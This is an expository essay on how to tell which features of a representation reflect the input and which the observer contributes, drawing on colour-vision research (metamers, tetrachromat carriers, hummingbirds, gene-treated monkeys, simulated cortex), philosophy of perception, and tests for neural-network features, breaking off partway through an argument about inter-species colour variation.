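# Which features of a representation come from the data and which from the observer

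## Data, observers and the stages between them

Animals and artificial neural networks turn input, such as light or text, into internal states that differ when the input differs. Any system that does this is an observer, and those internal states are its representation of the input. A feature is a distinction, a direction or a geometric structure that someone finds in a representation. Some features reflect the input and others come from the observer, but people can seldom tell which is which from the representation alone.

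Hue shows why it is difficult to tell which features come from the data and which from the observer. A pure light has one wavelength, and the visible wavelengths run along a line from about 400 nanometres (violet) to about 700 (red), so violet and red are at opposite ends. Yet people arrange hues in a circle, where purples that no single wavelength produces connect red to violet. Isaac Newton arranged the spectrum in a circle in his *Opticks* to predict the colours of mixed lights. Koenderink, van Doorn and Braun (2024), in *The well-tempered color circle*, credit artists of the early nineteenth century with the intuition that the order of hues must form a closed loop. Wilhelm Ostwald and then Erwin Schrödinger explained this formally about a century later.

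The circle also appears in measurements. *Estimating the perceived dimension of psychophysical stimuli* reanalyses an experiment in which 18 people looked at 36 hues, three times each, and rated every hue from 0 to 9 for its similarity to red, yellow, green and blue. The reanalysis converted the ratings into triplets, each recording which of two hues was closer to a third, and estimated how many dimensions a person's judgements required. For the three people whose results it plots, the estimate was two, which is the number a circle needs and one more than wavelength provides.

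The extra dimension could have come from several places. Light in nature is nearly always a mixture of wavelengths, so the line may describe the world poorly. The human eye samples that mixture with only three types of cone, the receptors that serve colour vision. The brain might impose its own order on colours, or might have learned one from a lifetime of seeing leaves, skin and sky. The experimenters also asked observers to rate hues against four colour names, which were fixed before anyone saw a hue. The main source turns out to be the way the three cone types respond to mixtures, but nobody could have worked that out from the circle alone.

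### Five stages

These candidates belong to five stages at which a feature can enter a representation.

| Stage | A person judging colours | A network trained on photographs |
|---|---|---|
| World | Lights, surfaces and what they do to each other | The same |
| Sensor | Three cone types | The camera's lens, filters and chip |
| Dataset | The scenes that person has met | The stored image files, with any labels |
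| Learner | The visual system and its capacity to change | Architecture, training target, optimiser |
| Method of analysis | The rating task and the statistics run on it | The tool that searches the network's internal states |

The two columns match only loosely in places. Nobody records an animal's dataset, and evolution has shaped both its sensor and its learner, so the stages are harder to separate in a retina than in a computer.

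When the learner is a network, it has three parts. The architecture is the design that engineers fix before training. The training target is the quantity that training is meant to improve, such as the accuracy of a guess at the next word. The optimiser is the procedure that adjusts the network step by step to improve that quantity. Many networks can fit the same data equally well, and the choice of these three parts favours some of them over others. Machine-learning researchers call this built-in preference an inductive bias.

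The order of the stages matters because losses accumulate. If two lights produce the same response in every receptor, no later stage can use that response to tell them apart. A later stage can estimate what an earlier one dropped, but only by using other information, as a person uses knowledge of bananas to guess the colour of one in a black-and-white photograph.

The last stage is easy to overlook because it is outside the observer. Researchers usually map colour space by asking people to rate the similarity of pairs of colours on a numerical scale, with no further instructions, and then using a program to place the colours in a space of few dimensions. *Geometrical structure of perceptual color space* reports that the geometry depends on the mental representation observers use while they judge. When people set midpoints between colours without being given a scheme, the colours seemed to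 clump into categories with no natural ordering. That should lower confidence in the hue result above a little, because its observers rated against red, yellow, green and blue, and the same people might have produced a less tidy figure in a different task.

### What a trained network contains

An artificial neural network is a large arithmetic function built from layers of simple units. Each unit takes a list of numbers x from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and a constant b, and passes the sum through a non-linear function f, so its output is f(w·x + b), where w is the list of weights. A common choice for f replaces negative sums with zero. The weights start out random, and an optimiser, rather than a person, adjusts them during training. It compares the network's output with the target on batch after batch of examples and nudges every weight in the direction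 that reduces the error.

The outputs of a network's units for a given input are its activations. A layer of 500 units produces 500 numbers for each photograph, so each photograph is a point in a 500-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a fixed list of 500 numbers. Multiplying each activation by the corresponding number in the list and adding the products gives the photograph's position along that direction. If the position rises steadily as the pictures get redder, the direction tracks redness. To find the shape that a set of hues forms, a researcher can feed in pictures of 36 hues and check whether the resulting points lie in a straight line, in a ring or in no order.

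It is harder to tell whether a direction that tracks redness also represents redness. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) describes a representation in engineering as an internal encoding that a model can use to perform some operation. For example, a network that learns to name objects from raw pixels may develop early layers that detect edges and later layers that respond to parts of objects. Philosophers require more before they grant that a state is about something, for a reason that Landau and Keren take from Jerry Fodor. A state that occurs whenever a dog is in view also occurs whenever the pattern of light that a dog reflects is in view, and in bad light a horse may trigger it. Correlation alone cannot determine whether the state represents dogs, the light they reflect, or dogs and badly lit horses. Fodor called this the disjunction problem.

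One family of replies holds that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating, given how the rest of the system uses it. Older versions derived this function from evolutionary history, which would leave artificial networks with no representational content. In Nicholas Shea's version, which Landau and Keren favour, the function can also come from learning and feedback. A researcher can partly test for such a function in a network by pushing the activations along the supposed redness direction and checking whether later layers respond as they would to a redder picture. If nothing downstream changes, the direction may be only a correlation that the researcher happened to find.

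Tracing where a feature comes from does not require a settled theory of content, only that the internal states register a difference. But Fodor's point still applies, because a direction can correlate both with something in the world and with an artefact of the camera.

### Three meanings of "intrinsic to the data"

People who find a striking structure in a network often describe it as intrinsic to the data. The phrase has at least three meanings.

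Saying that a feature comes from the data can mean that the structure is present in the world. Many flowers have markings that reflect ultraviolet light, which bees can see. Ordinary cameras block most ultraviolet light, so even a million photographs of these flowers can contain almost no trace of the markings.

Saying that a feature comes from the data can mean that the structure is present in the recorded dataset. The JPEG format compresses a picture in blocks of eight by eight pixels, and heavy compression leaves faint edges at the block boundaries. A network trained on such files can learn this grid, which is a real regularity in the data but is absent from the scenes photographed.

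Or it can mean that all observers share the structure. Nearly everyone sees the full moon as bigger near the horizon than overhead, but a photograph shows two discs of practically the same size. People agree about a difference that is in neither the sky nor the photograph, probably because they have similar visual systems. Agreement among a group of observers is therefore weak evidence about the world until one knows what else the group has in common.

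An argument that shifts from one meaning to another can look stronger than it is. For example, a researcher may show that a structure follows from the dataset and then write as though they had shown that it exists in the world.

### Selecting and adding

A radio tuned to one station plays music that really is being broadcast, and filters out a dozen other broadcasts. A neighbour tuned to a different station hears something else, and neither listener is mistaken. If the radio also has a faulty power supply that makes it hum, the hum is the same on every station and continues when the aerial is unplugged.

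The music is a selected feature because it corresponds to a difference in the input, one that this observer registers and another may ignore. The hum is an added feature, which corresponds to no difference in the input and comes from the observer. Both depend on the radio, since a different radio would have produced a different sound. But "it depends on the observer" is too blunt a conclusion, because a feature can depend on the observer and still accurately represent something outside it.

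In real cases, the features of a single representation often have different origins. A loudspeaker that exaggerates the bass adds no notes, but it changes how loud the notes are relative to each other. An arrangement can also have a different origin from the things in it. Each hue on the colour circle might correspond to some physical difference between lights, while the hues form a ring rather than a line for some other reason. So we have to ask where each feature comes from separately, including relations between other features.

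### Galileo, Locke, Berkeley and Kant on qualities

Philosophers were dividing up the properties of things in this way long before anyone could examine the inside of a visual system. In *The Assayer* (1623), Galileo Galilei writes that he cannot conceive of a body without a shape, a size relative to other things, a place, and motion or rest, but that he can conceive of it without its being red or white, bitter or sweet. He concludes that tastes, odours and colours are "mere names" as far as the object is concerned, and would vanish if living creatures did.

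His best illustration is a tickle. He moves his hand over a marble statue and then over a living man. The motion is the same, but only the man feels tickled, so the tickling belongs to the man. A feather drawn under the nose is almost unbearable but barely noticeable elsewhere. This is already a controlled comparison, with the stimulus held constant and the receiver varied.

However, the conclusion conflates two things that the radio example separates. Galilei also explains that high tones come from frequent waves in the air and low tones from sparse ones. Pitch therefore corresponds to a difference outside the ear, which makes it a selected feature, even if the way a high note sounds exists only in a listener. The tickle is a less clear case, since it needs a feather but depends heavily on where the feather lands. He says almost nothing about vision and admits that he understands little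 of it.

John Locke gave the division its lasting names, primary and secondary qualities. The primary ones include extension, figure, motion, solidity and number, and on his account our ideas of them resemble something in the body. Colours, sounds and tastes are secondary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Color* entry, which also attributes the position to René Descartes, reconstructs it as a distinction between the concept of colour as a quality in experience and the concept of colour as a power in an object to cause such experiences. On this view, an apple has only the power. The entry lists Boyle, Newton, Maxwell and Helmholtz among the physicists who held some such view. Modern philosophers have at least nine rival theories of colour.

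George Berkeley objected that the argument proves too much. If heat is only in the mind because the same water feels warm to one hand and cold to the other, then shape and size must be only in the mind too, because they also vary with the perceiver. His *Three Dialogues* (1713) gives the example of a mite, which is barely visible to people but must see its own foot as fairly large, though the foot cannot have two sizes at once. Berkeley also suggests looking at an object with one eye bare and the other through a microscope, so that it appears small, smooth and round to one eye and large, uneven and angular to the other.

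Hylas, who defends matter in the dialogue, suggests that great and small are relative but that there may be an absolute extension beneath them. His opponent Philonous replies that nobody can form an idea of extension that has no particular size or shape. That reply seems weak because we measure extension by ratios. A person and a mite could disagree about how big the foot looks and still agree on how many times it fits into the leg. Colour has no equally simple ratio, so Locke's division may survive in a reduced form, as a difference in how easily observers can correct for their own contribution.

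In *A Treatise Concerning the Principles of Human Knowledge* (1710), Berkeley concedes that arguing from variation in perception mainly proves that we cannot tell by our senses which colour or extension is an object's true one, rather than that outward objects have none. He bases his stronger conclusion, that no such qualities exist outside a mind, on a separate argument that an idea can resemble only another idea. Disagreement between observers is evidence that the observer contributes something, but it does not establish how much comes from the world.

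Immanuel Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) argues that the observer contributes space itself, as the form in which human beings receive anything as outside themselves. A person must already have the representation of space to experience two sensations as coming from different places, so experience cannot have supplied it. Kant adds that we can imagine space with nothing in it but not the absence of space. He warns against using colour to illustrate his view, because a rose may differ in colour from one observer to the next, whereas without space there could be no outer objects for us at all.

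If Kant is right, space is a contribution that every human observer makes, so no comparison among human beings would reveal it. Kant says that we cannot judge whether other thinking beings are bound by the same conditions. His argument concerns what experience presupposes, and it would be a stretch to treat it as a theory of how the brain is wired. Still, it implies that any method that compares observers can reveal only the contributions on which they differ.

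### Three tests

The most direct test of where a feature comes from is to change one stage and hold the rest fixed. For example, a researcher can train two architectures on the same photographs, or one architecture on photographs from two cameras, and see whether the feature changes. If it does, the altered stage affects it but isn't necessarily its only source, because a feature can depend on two stages together. If the feature stays the same, the stage may be irrelevant, or the two versions may have been too alike to show its effect. The test works well on neural networks but badly on animals, because two species with different cone cells also differ in brain, diet and habitat.

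Another test is to derive the feature from statistics of the data. Suppose that "salt" and "pepper" tend to appear near the same words in a large body of text. A table of word counts is then enough to predict, without a network, that a representation built on such counts will place them close together. When such a prediction matches what a trained network contains, the dataset and the assumptions of the derivation are sufficient to produce the feature. Those assumptions have to specify what is being optimised and in how many dimensions, so the derivation includes a simple learner of its own. A match does not show whether the network learned the feature in the same way, or why the data has those statistics, which may come from the world, the camera or writers' habits.

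The remaining test checks whether the feature still appears in an untrained system or on random input. Either change alone can leave structure from the data in place. Random weights in a wide layer tend to keep similar inputs close together and dissimilar ones apart, so if an untrained network receives real photographs, a ring in the input can still appear in its representation. If a trained network receives noise, its weights may still carry structure from the training data. Only an untrained network on random input excludes both sources, and a feature that appears there must come from the architecture or the method of analysis. Running the same method on plain random numbers helps to separate those two.

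The absence of a feature before training is even weaker evidence. If the feature appears afterwards, it could have come from the dataset, the training target or the optimiser, since all three act only during training. To separate their effects, a researcher can train the same network on noise, or on real data in shuffled order, and check whether the feature still appears. No such control exists for an animal. A newborn has seen very little, but its eyes and brain evolved over hundreds of millions of years in a structured world.

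## How many dimensions colour has for animals with one to four cone types

The number of cone types varies between species and between people. A gene-therapy experiment published in 2009 also changed the number within a monkey's lifetime. Colour is therefore one of the few cases where researchers can compare living observers with different sensors and count the dimensions of colour each one sees. The count usually equals the number of cone types, but it is lower for most women who have four types. Part of the reason may be the surfaces around them rather than their eyes.

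### From a spectrum to a few numbers

The light that reaches the eye from a leaf depends on the illumination and on the leaf's reflectance, which is the proportion of light it reflects at each wavelength. Let I(λ) be the amount of illumination at wavelength λ, R(λ) the reflectance, and S(λ) the sensitivity of a cone type to that wavelength. The cone's response then depends on a single quantity:

c = ∫ I(λ) R(λ) S(λ) dλ

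The total is the sum, across the visible range, of the product of the three values at each wavelength. Real cones respond non-linearly to this total, but two lights with the same total still produce the same response. The pigment in a cone changes in the same way whichever wavelength it absorbs, so a strong response may come from a little light near the wavelength the cone is most sensitive to or a lot of light far from it.

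An animal with n cone types reduces a spectrum, which has a value at every wavelength, to n numbers, and the rest of its visual system receives no other information about the spectrum.

Metamers are physically different lights that look the same to a given observer. For example, suppose that light comes in only four wavelength bands, ordered from short to long, and that an eye has short-, medium- and long-wavelength cones with sensitivities S = (1, 1, 0, 0), M = (0, 1, 1, 0) and L = (0, 0, 1, 1). A light with energies (2, 1, 2, 1) produces responses of 2 + 1 = 3 in S, 1 + 2 = 3 in M and 2 + 1 = 3 in L. A light with energies (1, 2, 1, 2) also produces 3, 3 and 3, so this eye cannot tell the two lights apart, even though they differ in every band. Colour screens depend on metamers, since a screen can show the yellow of a lemon with a mixture of red and green light whose spectrum is quite different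 from the lemon's.

The difference between the two lights is (1, −1, 1, −1), and all three cones have zero response to that pattern. A fourth cone type, Q = (1, 0, 0, 0), has a total of 2 for one light and 1 for the other, so it distinguishes them. With four bands and these four cone types, the eye has no metamers. Real light has far more than four independent bands, so every real eye has metamers, and an additional cone type removes only some of them.

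A fourth cone type does not always add a dimension. A cone with sensitivity (1, 1, 1, 1) gives 6 for both lights, because its sensitivity is the sum of S and L, so its response is always the sum of theirs. A new type adds a dimension only if its sensitivity is not a weighted sum of the others. If its sensitivity is close to such a sum, it still adds a dimension, but its response differs so little from a weighted sum of the other cones' responses that noise in the receptors can hide the difference.

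### Why hue forms a circle for most people

For an eye with three cone types, every light is a point in a three-dimensional space whose coordinates are the three totals. Doubling the light's intensity doubles all three, so dividing each total by their sum removes the effect of intensity. The three fractions add up to one, so any two of them fix the third, and the possible colours lie within a flat triangle. In general, with n cone types, colour has n − 1 dimensions once intensity is removed.

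One point in the triangle corresponds to white. Hue is roughly a colour's direction from white, and saturation is its distance from white. The directions around a point in a plane form a circle. The colours of a dichromat, which has two cone types, lie along a line, so there are only two directions from any point. *Orthogonal Relations and Color Constancy in Dichromatic Colorblindness* notes that people with the common red-green forms of dichromacy see only two hues, blue and yellow. The colours of a tetrachromat, which has four cone types, fill a solid with four corners, and the directions around a point inside it form a sphere.

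| Cone types that contribute | Primary lights needed to match any light | Dimensions without intensity | Shape of hue | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | No hue | A person with one working cone type |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | Two points | Male squirrel monkeys |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | A circle | Most people, honeybees |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | A sphere | Probably birds |

This explains how a line of wavelengths can produce a ring of hues. Inside the triangle, pure wavelengths trace a curve that goes most of the way around white, and the purples, which are mixtures of the two ends of the spectrum, close the gap. Three cone types are therefore enough to produce the ring if whoever draws it ignores intensity and measures directions from white, and the brain need not add a special order of its own. The derivation explains only why the hues form a closed loop, not how far apart people judge neighbouring hues to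 be or why a few hues seem more basic than the rest.

The same geometry predicts that a dichromat has a neutral point, a wavelength that it cannot tell from white or grey. As wavelength increases, a dichromat's colours move along the line from one side of white to the other, so they must pass through white at some wavelength. A trichromat has no neutral point, because the curve of pure wavelengths goes around white instead of through it. A tetrachromat's hues would form a sphere, and pure wavelengths would trace only a curve on it, so nearly all of those hues would be ones that no single wavelength can produce.

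### Counting primaries instead of cones

The number of cone types sets only an upper limit on the number of dimensions, because later cells may merge the signals of two types or never compare them. *What we can learn from nature to restore human vision* describes the extreme case, mantis shrimp, which have up to 16 classes of receptor, some for ultraviolet or polarised light, and recognise colours by scanning, without fine comparisons between the classes. Having 16 classes of receptor therefore does not imply that a mantis shrimp has 16-dimensional colour vision.

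Colour matching measures how many dimensions of colour an observer can distinguish. The observer looks at a test light next to a mixture of a few fixed lights, the primaries, and adjusts the amount of each primary until the two sides look identical. If the observer's visual system reduces each light to n independent numbers, a match has to equalise all n of them, which generally takes n adjustable primaries, just as n equations generally require n unknowns. Sometimes the required amount of a primary is negative, in which case the experimenter adds that primary to the test light instead. James Clerk Maxwell showed in the 1850s that most people need three primaries and that red-green colour-blind people need two.

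To show that an observer is a trichromat, an experimenter must show that three primaries can match every test light and that no two primaries can. The result applies to the eye and brain together, since merging the signals of two cone types at any stage would reduce the number of primaries required. Matching also avoids the weakness of similarity ratings, which change with how people approach the task, because the observer only has to say whether two patches look the same.

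### Women with four cone types

The genes for the human M and L pigments are on the X chromosome. About 6% of men have an altered version of one of these genes, which moves the peak sensitivity of one pigment closer to that of the other. Their mothers have the altered gene on one X chromosome and normal genes on the other. Each cone cell uses only one of the two X chromosomes, so the mothers' retinas are mosaics of S, M and L cones and a fourth type with the altered pigment. About 12% of women carry such a gene, so tetrachromacy would be common if four cone types were enough to produce it.

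In *The dimensionality of color vision in carriers of anomalous trichromacy*, Jordan, Deeb and colleagues (2010) tested the mothers of colour-anomalous boys. Twenty-four of the women carried deuteranomaly, the more common form, in which the altered M pigment peaks closer to L. They first took the Rayleigh match test, in which a person tries to match a pure orange light with a mixture of red and green. S cones hardly respond to any of these lights, so most people need to equalise the responses of only two cone types. They can always find a match by adjusting the ratio of red to green and the brightness of the orange. A woman who could use three long-wavelength cone types would have to equalise three responses with the same two adjustments, so she should find no match. One of the 24, labelled cDa29 in the study, rejected every match.

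To rule out the possibility that cDa29 was simply fussy, Jordan and colleagues gave 18 of the 24 women a version of the test with right and wrong answers. Each trial consisted of three 150-millisecond flashes, two of orange light (590 nm) and one of a mixture of red (670 nm) and green (546 nm), and the woman had to pick out the mixture. A computer presented 90 combinations of colour ratio and brightness three times in random order. The control participants and the other carriers slowed down and made errors over a range of ratios. cDa29 made no errors, responded faster than anyone else, and was just as accurate two months later.

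In the last behavioural test, nine of the women rated the dissimilarity of 15 painted discs on a scale from 0 to 10, and a program arranged the discs in space according to the ratings. The discs came in two sets, each painted with a different pair of pigments, and the experimenters had calculated that the sets would fall along a single line for a normal eye but separate for someone with the hybrid cone. Four carriers separated the sets, and none of the 16 control participants did. One of the four was cDa29, whose two colour-anomalous sons also separated the sets, while her son with normal colour vision did not. This is weaker evidence than the flash test because Jordan and colleagues did not correct for the number of correlations they calculated, and the other three carriers had all made the usual errors in the flash test.

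The spacing of the pigments explains part of why cDa29 is unusual. Her DNA implies M, hybrid and L cones with peaks at about 530, 545 and 557 nm, so her hybrid and L cones are some 12 nm apart. That is at the top of the 1 to 12 nm range that *Color contrast adaptation and compensation in color deficiencies* gives for anomalous eyes, compared with roughly 25 nm between normal M and L cones. But another woman in the study had a separation of 11 nm and unremarkable results, while one with only 4 nm could tell the discs apart. The proportions of the different cones and the wiring behind them may also matter. Konstantakopoulou, Rodriguez-Carmona and Barbur (2012), in *Processing of color signals in female carriers of color vision deficiency*, suggest that signals from hybrid cones may pool with those from the nearest normal type, in which case an eye with four cone types would have only three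 signals.

cDa29 could have passed without having a four-dimensional colour space. If her retina had coarse patches with the hybrid cone and coarse patches without it, she could have relied on whichever patch told the lights apart in a given trial. The lights might then have looked blotchy to her, and when the experimenters asked, she said that they did not. Jordan and colleagues credit her with tetrachromatic behaviour and leave open whether four independent signals reach her brain. Since they looked for mothers of boys with unusually precise colour matching, who seemed the likeliest candidates, one in 24 may overestimate how common her ability is.

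### Hummingbirds and colours outside the rainbow

Birds have four cone types that are much more widely spaced, including one for ultraviolet or violet light. Stoddard, Eyster and colleagues (2020), in *Wild hummingbirds discriminate nonspectral colors*, tested whether wild broad-tailed hummingbirds in Colorado could distinguish colours that no single wavelength produces. They define "nonspectral" narrowly, as colours that mainly stimulate cone types that are not neighbours in the spectrum. People have one such colour, purple, which mainly stimulates S and L cones. An animal with four cone types could have five: ultraviolet with red, ultraviolet with green, purple, ultraviolet with purple and ultraviolet with yellow.

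The team built two tubes, each with an ultraviolet, a blue, a green and a red LED behind a diffuser, and placed them about a metre apart. One tube showed a colour beside a saucer of sugar solution, and the other showed a different colour beside a saucer of water. They kept swapping the two so that birds could not rely on location, and recorded which saucer each bird visited first. Over three summers they ran 19 experiments and logged more than 6,000 visits. Because they had marked only some of the birds, they used a statistical model to distinguish birds that had learned the task from newcomers, and to estimate how often an experienced bird chose the rewarded colour.

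Across the 13 nonspectral experiments, that probability averaged 0.83, compared with 0.58 when both tubes showed the same colour. Random choice should give 0.5 in this control, but the model assumed that no experienced bird does worse than chance, which probably raised the estimate.

In the most informative comparison, the hummingbirds distinguished a mixture of 33% ultraviolet and 44% green from one of 59% ultraviolet and 27% green. The team estimates that both mixtures stimulate the green-sensitive cone about equally, so the birds could not have told the mixtures apart with that cone alone. The ultraviolet-sensitive cone responds differently to the two, but the researchers suspect that these birds do not distinguish pure ultraviolet lights by brightness. The most likely explanation is that some later cell compares the signals from the two cone types.

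A bird's ability to tell many pairs of colours apart does not prove that its colour vision has four dimensions, because it does not show that three primaries would fail to match some light. Stoddard and colleagues acknowledge this and say that strong support could come from colour-mixing experiments showing that four primaries are both necessary and sufficient to match any light.

They also estimated how often nonspectral colours occur outside the experiment, using models of each visual system to classify 965 measurements of plumage and 2,350 of plants. The models classified about 30% of the plumage colours and 35% of the plant colours as nonspectral for a hummingbird, compared with 7% and 19% for a person. These figures assume the four-cornered colour space that the behavioural experiments were meant to support, so they are not independent evidence for it. But the spectra were measured from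 real feathers and petals. If hummingbirds do see these extra hues, the hues are selected features, which correspond to differences in reflected light that a human eye discards.

### Adult monkeys with an added pigment

A hummingbird and a person differ in many ways besides their cones. Mancuso, Hauswirth and colleagues (2009), in *Gene therapy for red–green colour blindness in adult primates*, came much closer to changing only the sensor. They worked with two adult squirrel monkeys that had been red-green colour-blind since birth because they lacked the L-pigment gene.

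The monkeys learned to touch a patch of coloured dots among grey ones on a screen for a juice reward. The dots varied in size and brightness, so the monkeys could find the patch only by its colour. Over more than a year, each monkey was tested three times on 16 hues. Both monkeys always failed on a blue-green near 490 nm and on its complement, a red-violet, which are the neutral points of a dichromat with S and M cones. The researchers then injected a virus that carried the human L-pigment gene behind the monkeys' retinas. An estimated 15 to 36% of the M cones began to produce the new pigment alongside their own.

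About 20 weeks later, both monkeys began to see the blue-green and red-violet patches. They now needed a saturation of about 0.08 on the test's scale to find them, where previously they had failed even at the maximum of 0.11. They remained less sensitive than a female with natural trichromatic vision, who needed less than 0.03. Their improvement lasted for the more than two years covered by the report.

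Mancuso and colleagues tested further hues between 496 and 507 nm, because the new pigment might only have moved the neutral point to a different wavelength, leaving the monkeys still dichromatic. Together with 490 nm, these hues span the places where the neutral point could have moved, and the team found none. Three other monkeys had received a smaller dose of a virus that probably did not work properly, and their retinas showed no reliable change. The one whose colour vision the team tested was still colour-blind a year later, so the injection itself was not responsible for the treated monkeys' new colour vision.

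The monkeys' brains might still have treated the altered cones as ordinary M cones. A blue-green patch would then stimulate neighbouring cones unequally and look speckled, which might be enough for the monkeys to find it among grey dots. But they also picked out blue-green against a red-violet background, which would be hard to explain if both colours merely looked speckled. A matching experiment would have been more conclusive.

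It is less clear what changed in the monkeys' brains. Mancuso and colleagues conclude that the improvement required no rewiring, because it coincided with the new pigment reaching high levels. The new cones may have split the existing blue-yellow circuits into two kinds with different sensitivities. *Plasticity in perception*, a later review, considers it uncertain whether the monkeys used existing pathways or recalibrated them. In either case, a new pigment in an adult eye was enough to add a dimension to what the animal could discriminate. Thresholds cannot show whether the monkeys also had new sensations.

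### Olo

An additional cone type adds a dimension to colour vision. In *Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale* (2025), Fong and colleagues instead extended the range of colours within the three dimensions that people already have.

The sensitivities of human cones overlap, so any light that stimulates M cones also stimulates L or S cones. Many combinations of the three cone responses therefore never occur in ordinary vision, including any in which M responds alone. The four-band example has the same overlap, since band two stimulates both S and M and band three stimulates both M and L.

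Fong and colleagues mapped the type of each cone in a small patch of a volunteer's retina, tracked the eye's movements and aimed tiny doses of laser light at the M cones one by one. They named the resulting colour "olo" after its ideal coordinates, zero for L, one for M and zero for S. The five people who saw it described an extraordinarily saturated blue-green. To match it with light of a single wavelength, they had to add white to olo, so olo was more saturated than the purest natural light of similar hue. When the experimenters deliberately made the aim less precise, so that the light fell on cones of every type, the volunteers saw the ordinary green of the laser. Some light still spills onto neighbouring cones, so the experiment only partly isolated the M cones.

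Seeing olo does not make anyone a tetrachromat, because olo still has only three coordinates. It shows that the visual system can process combinations of cone responses that no spectrum causes. Seeing a distinct colour therefore does not prove that a distinct kind of light corresponds to it.

### A simulated cortex that finds the number of cone types

In the part of the retina that serves sharp vision, each optic nerve fibre mainly carries the signal of one cone, and the signal doesn't indicate the cone's type. Kotani and Ng (2024), in *A Computational Framework for Modeling Emergence of Color Vision*, simulated an eye and a cortex to see whether the cortex could infer the number of cone types from the signals alone.

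Their simulated retina has 256 by 256 cones with a random arrangement of types. It views everyday scenes from a set of 900 photographs, taken with a camera that records 31 wavelength channels, and makes small random eye movements. The cortex is a trainable model that receives only the optic nerve signal and has to predict what the signal will be a moment later. It does so in a series of steps:

1. It decodes the current signal O(t) into an internal image, in which the colour at each point is a list of N numbers.
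2. It shifts that image by the estimated movement of the eye.
3. It encodes the shifted image back into a predicted signal.

Training adjusts the model to reduce the squared difference between prediction and reality, ‖O(t+dt) − Ψ(Ω(Φ(O(t))))‖², where Φ is the decoder, Ω the shift and Ψ the encoder.

Eye movements make colour learnable. A spot in the scene that falls on an L cone at one moment may fall on an M cone at the next. To predict the M cone's response, the model has to store enough about the spot to work out how either cone type would respond. With three cone types, one number per spot is too few, and more than three would not improve the predictions.

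Kotani and Ng then tested the trained model with a simulation of Maxwell's colour matching, using 100 wavelengths as test lights and a large number of randomly chosen sets of primaries. The model's colour vision had as many dimensions as its retina had cone types, from one to four. With three cone types, it had one dimension after 700 training steps and two after 1,200, before it reached three. It reached three from different random starting points and with different proportions of cones, and the amounts of each primary it needed closely resembled 1955 measurements on human volunteers.

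Kotani and Ng built a lot of information about the eye into their model, though not the number of colour dimensions. They divided the decoder into parts that undo the inhibition between neighbouring cells, assign each cone a colour type and correct its position. These are the same three properties that vary in their simulated retina, so the model starts with the right list of unknowns. It also assumes that the scene stays still and that its image shifts as a whole when the eye moves. The model can't find more than N dimensions, where N is the length of the colour list. It also includes a network that fills in the missing colour values between cones, much as a digital camera does between its red, green and blue pixels. Without that network, the model had only one-dimensional colour vision despite its three cone types. So a learner can get the number of dimensions from the signal, provided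 that it starts with a fairly accurate model of the eye.

The simulation also included a cortex that took the raw optic nerve signal as its percept, without processing it. The same patch of colour then looked so different at different places on the retina that colour matching could not begin. Kotani and Ng conclude that colour vision requires some kind of inference in the cortex. The test shows that something has to combine signals from cones of different types, but not that the combining must be learned, because the test removed the processing as well as the learning. An innate circuit would face a practical difficulty, though, since the arrangement of cones differs from one retina to the next.

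Kotani and Ng repeated the monkey experiment in simulation by turning about 60% of a trained dichromat's M cones into L cones. Its colour vision remained two-dimensional at first and became three-dimensional only after more training. This result is in tension with the conclusion that the real monkeys needed no rewiring. The timing in the monkeys doesn't show whether their brains had to adjust, because their new pigment built up over many weeks and a brain that adjusted within days would have shown the same pattern. Such an adjustment might also change the strength of existing connections without creating new ones.

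### How much variation natural surfaces offer

A fourth cone type is of use only if the world contains differences for it to register. Most natural reflectance curves are smooth, because the pigments in leaves, skin and soil absorb light over broad ranges of wavelength. A smooth curve needs few numbers to describe it. Researchers approximate reflectance as a weighted sum of k fixed curves, or basis functions:

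R(λ) ≈ a₁B₁(λ) + a₂B₂(λ) + … + aₖBₖ(λ)

The curves B are the same for all surfaces, and only the weights a differ. Under a given illumination, every cone's total is a weighted sum of the same k numbers, so the responses of any number of cone types can vary in at most k dimensions. If three curves described every surface exactly, and the three human cone types could recover their weights, a fourth cone's response would always be predictable from the other three, and an animal would gain nothing from having it.

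Laurence Maloney (1986), in *Evaluation of linear models of surface spectral reflectance with small numbers of parameters*, analysed two large collections of measured surfaces and concluded that describing their reflectance accurately takes five to seven curves. When he gave more weight to the wavelengths human eyes are sensitive to, three or four were enough. A fourth cone type could therefore pick up some further variation in natural surfaces, but not much within the range that human cones already cover. The number of dimensions in natural colours also depends partly on the eye that sees them.

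Q was useful in the four-band example because the two lights rose and fell in intensity from band to band, which light from natural surfaces seldom does. An extra cone type adds most when it samples wavelengths that the others miss, as a bird's ultraviolet-sensitive cone does. The human hybrid cone adds less because it peaks between two cone types whose sensitivities already overlap heavily.

Kotani and Ng tested how a fourth cone's peak wavelength affects colour vision by adding one of two cone types to a simulated human retina. One, based on a pigeon's, peaked at 506 nm, in the wide gap between S and M, and the other, based on the human hybrid, peaked at 545 nm, between M at 530 and L at 560. They trained the simulated cortex on everyday scenes, on the same scenes with 100 added colour patches designed for that four-cone eye, and on scenes with idealised patches in which each cone type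 could take any value independently of the others. Four-dimensional colour vision emerged with all three training sets for the pigeon cone, but only with the idealised patches for the human one. Those patches may require combinations of cone responses that, like olo, real light cannot produce.

When trained on everyday scenes, the simulated cortex learned only three dimensions of colour, even though the retina had four cone types. The retina could register the extra differences, but they were too small or too rare in those scenes for the cortex to learn. The same may be true of most of the women Jordan and colleagues tested. Their paper cites earlier modelling that also found too little information in natural scenes for a visual system to learn a fourth cone signal. But cDa29 presumably grew up among ordinary surfaces too, so if she really has four-dimensional colour vision, it must be possible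 to develop it among such surfaces.

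## What differences between species show about whether colours belong to objects

When a pigeon and a person look at the same flower, the pigeon probably sees a colour that the person does not. Pigeons have at least four cone types and respond to light from about 350 to 720 nanometres. Such differences seem to provide a reason to locate colours in the observer, in addition to the reasons Galileo and Locke gave. The opposing view is that colours are mind-independent. On this view, being yellow is different from looking yellow to somebody, so the flower would be yellow even if nobody had ever seen it.

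Allen (2009), in *Inter-species variation in colour perception*, sets out the argument against mind-independence in a general form. Applied to the flower, with P standing for whatever colour the pigeon sees, it runs as follows:

1. The flower appears yellow to the person and P to the pigeon.
2. Yellow and P are incompatible, so the flower cannot be both.
3. There is no non-arbitrary reason to think that the flower really is one of these colours and merely appears to be the other.
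4. Therefore the flower is really neither yellow nor P.

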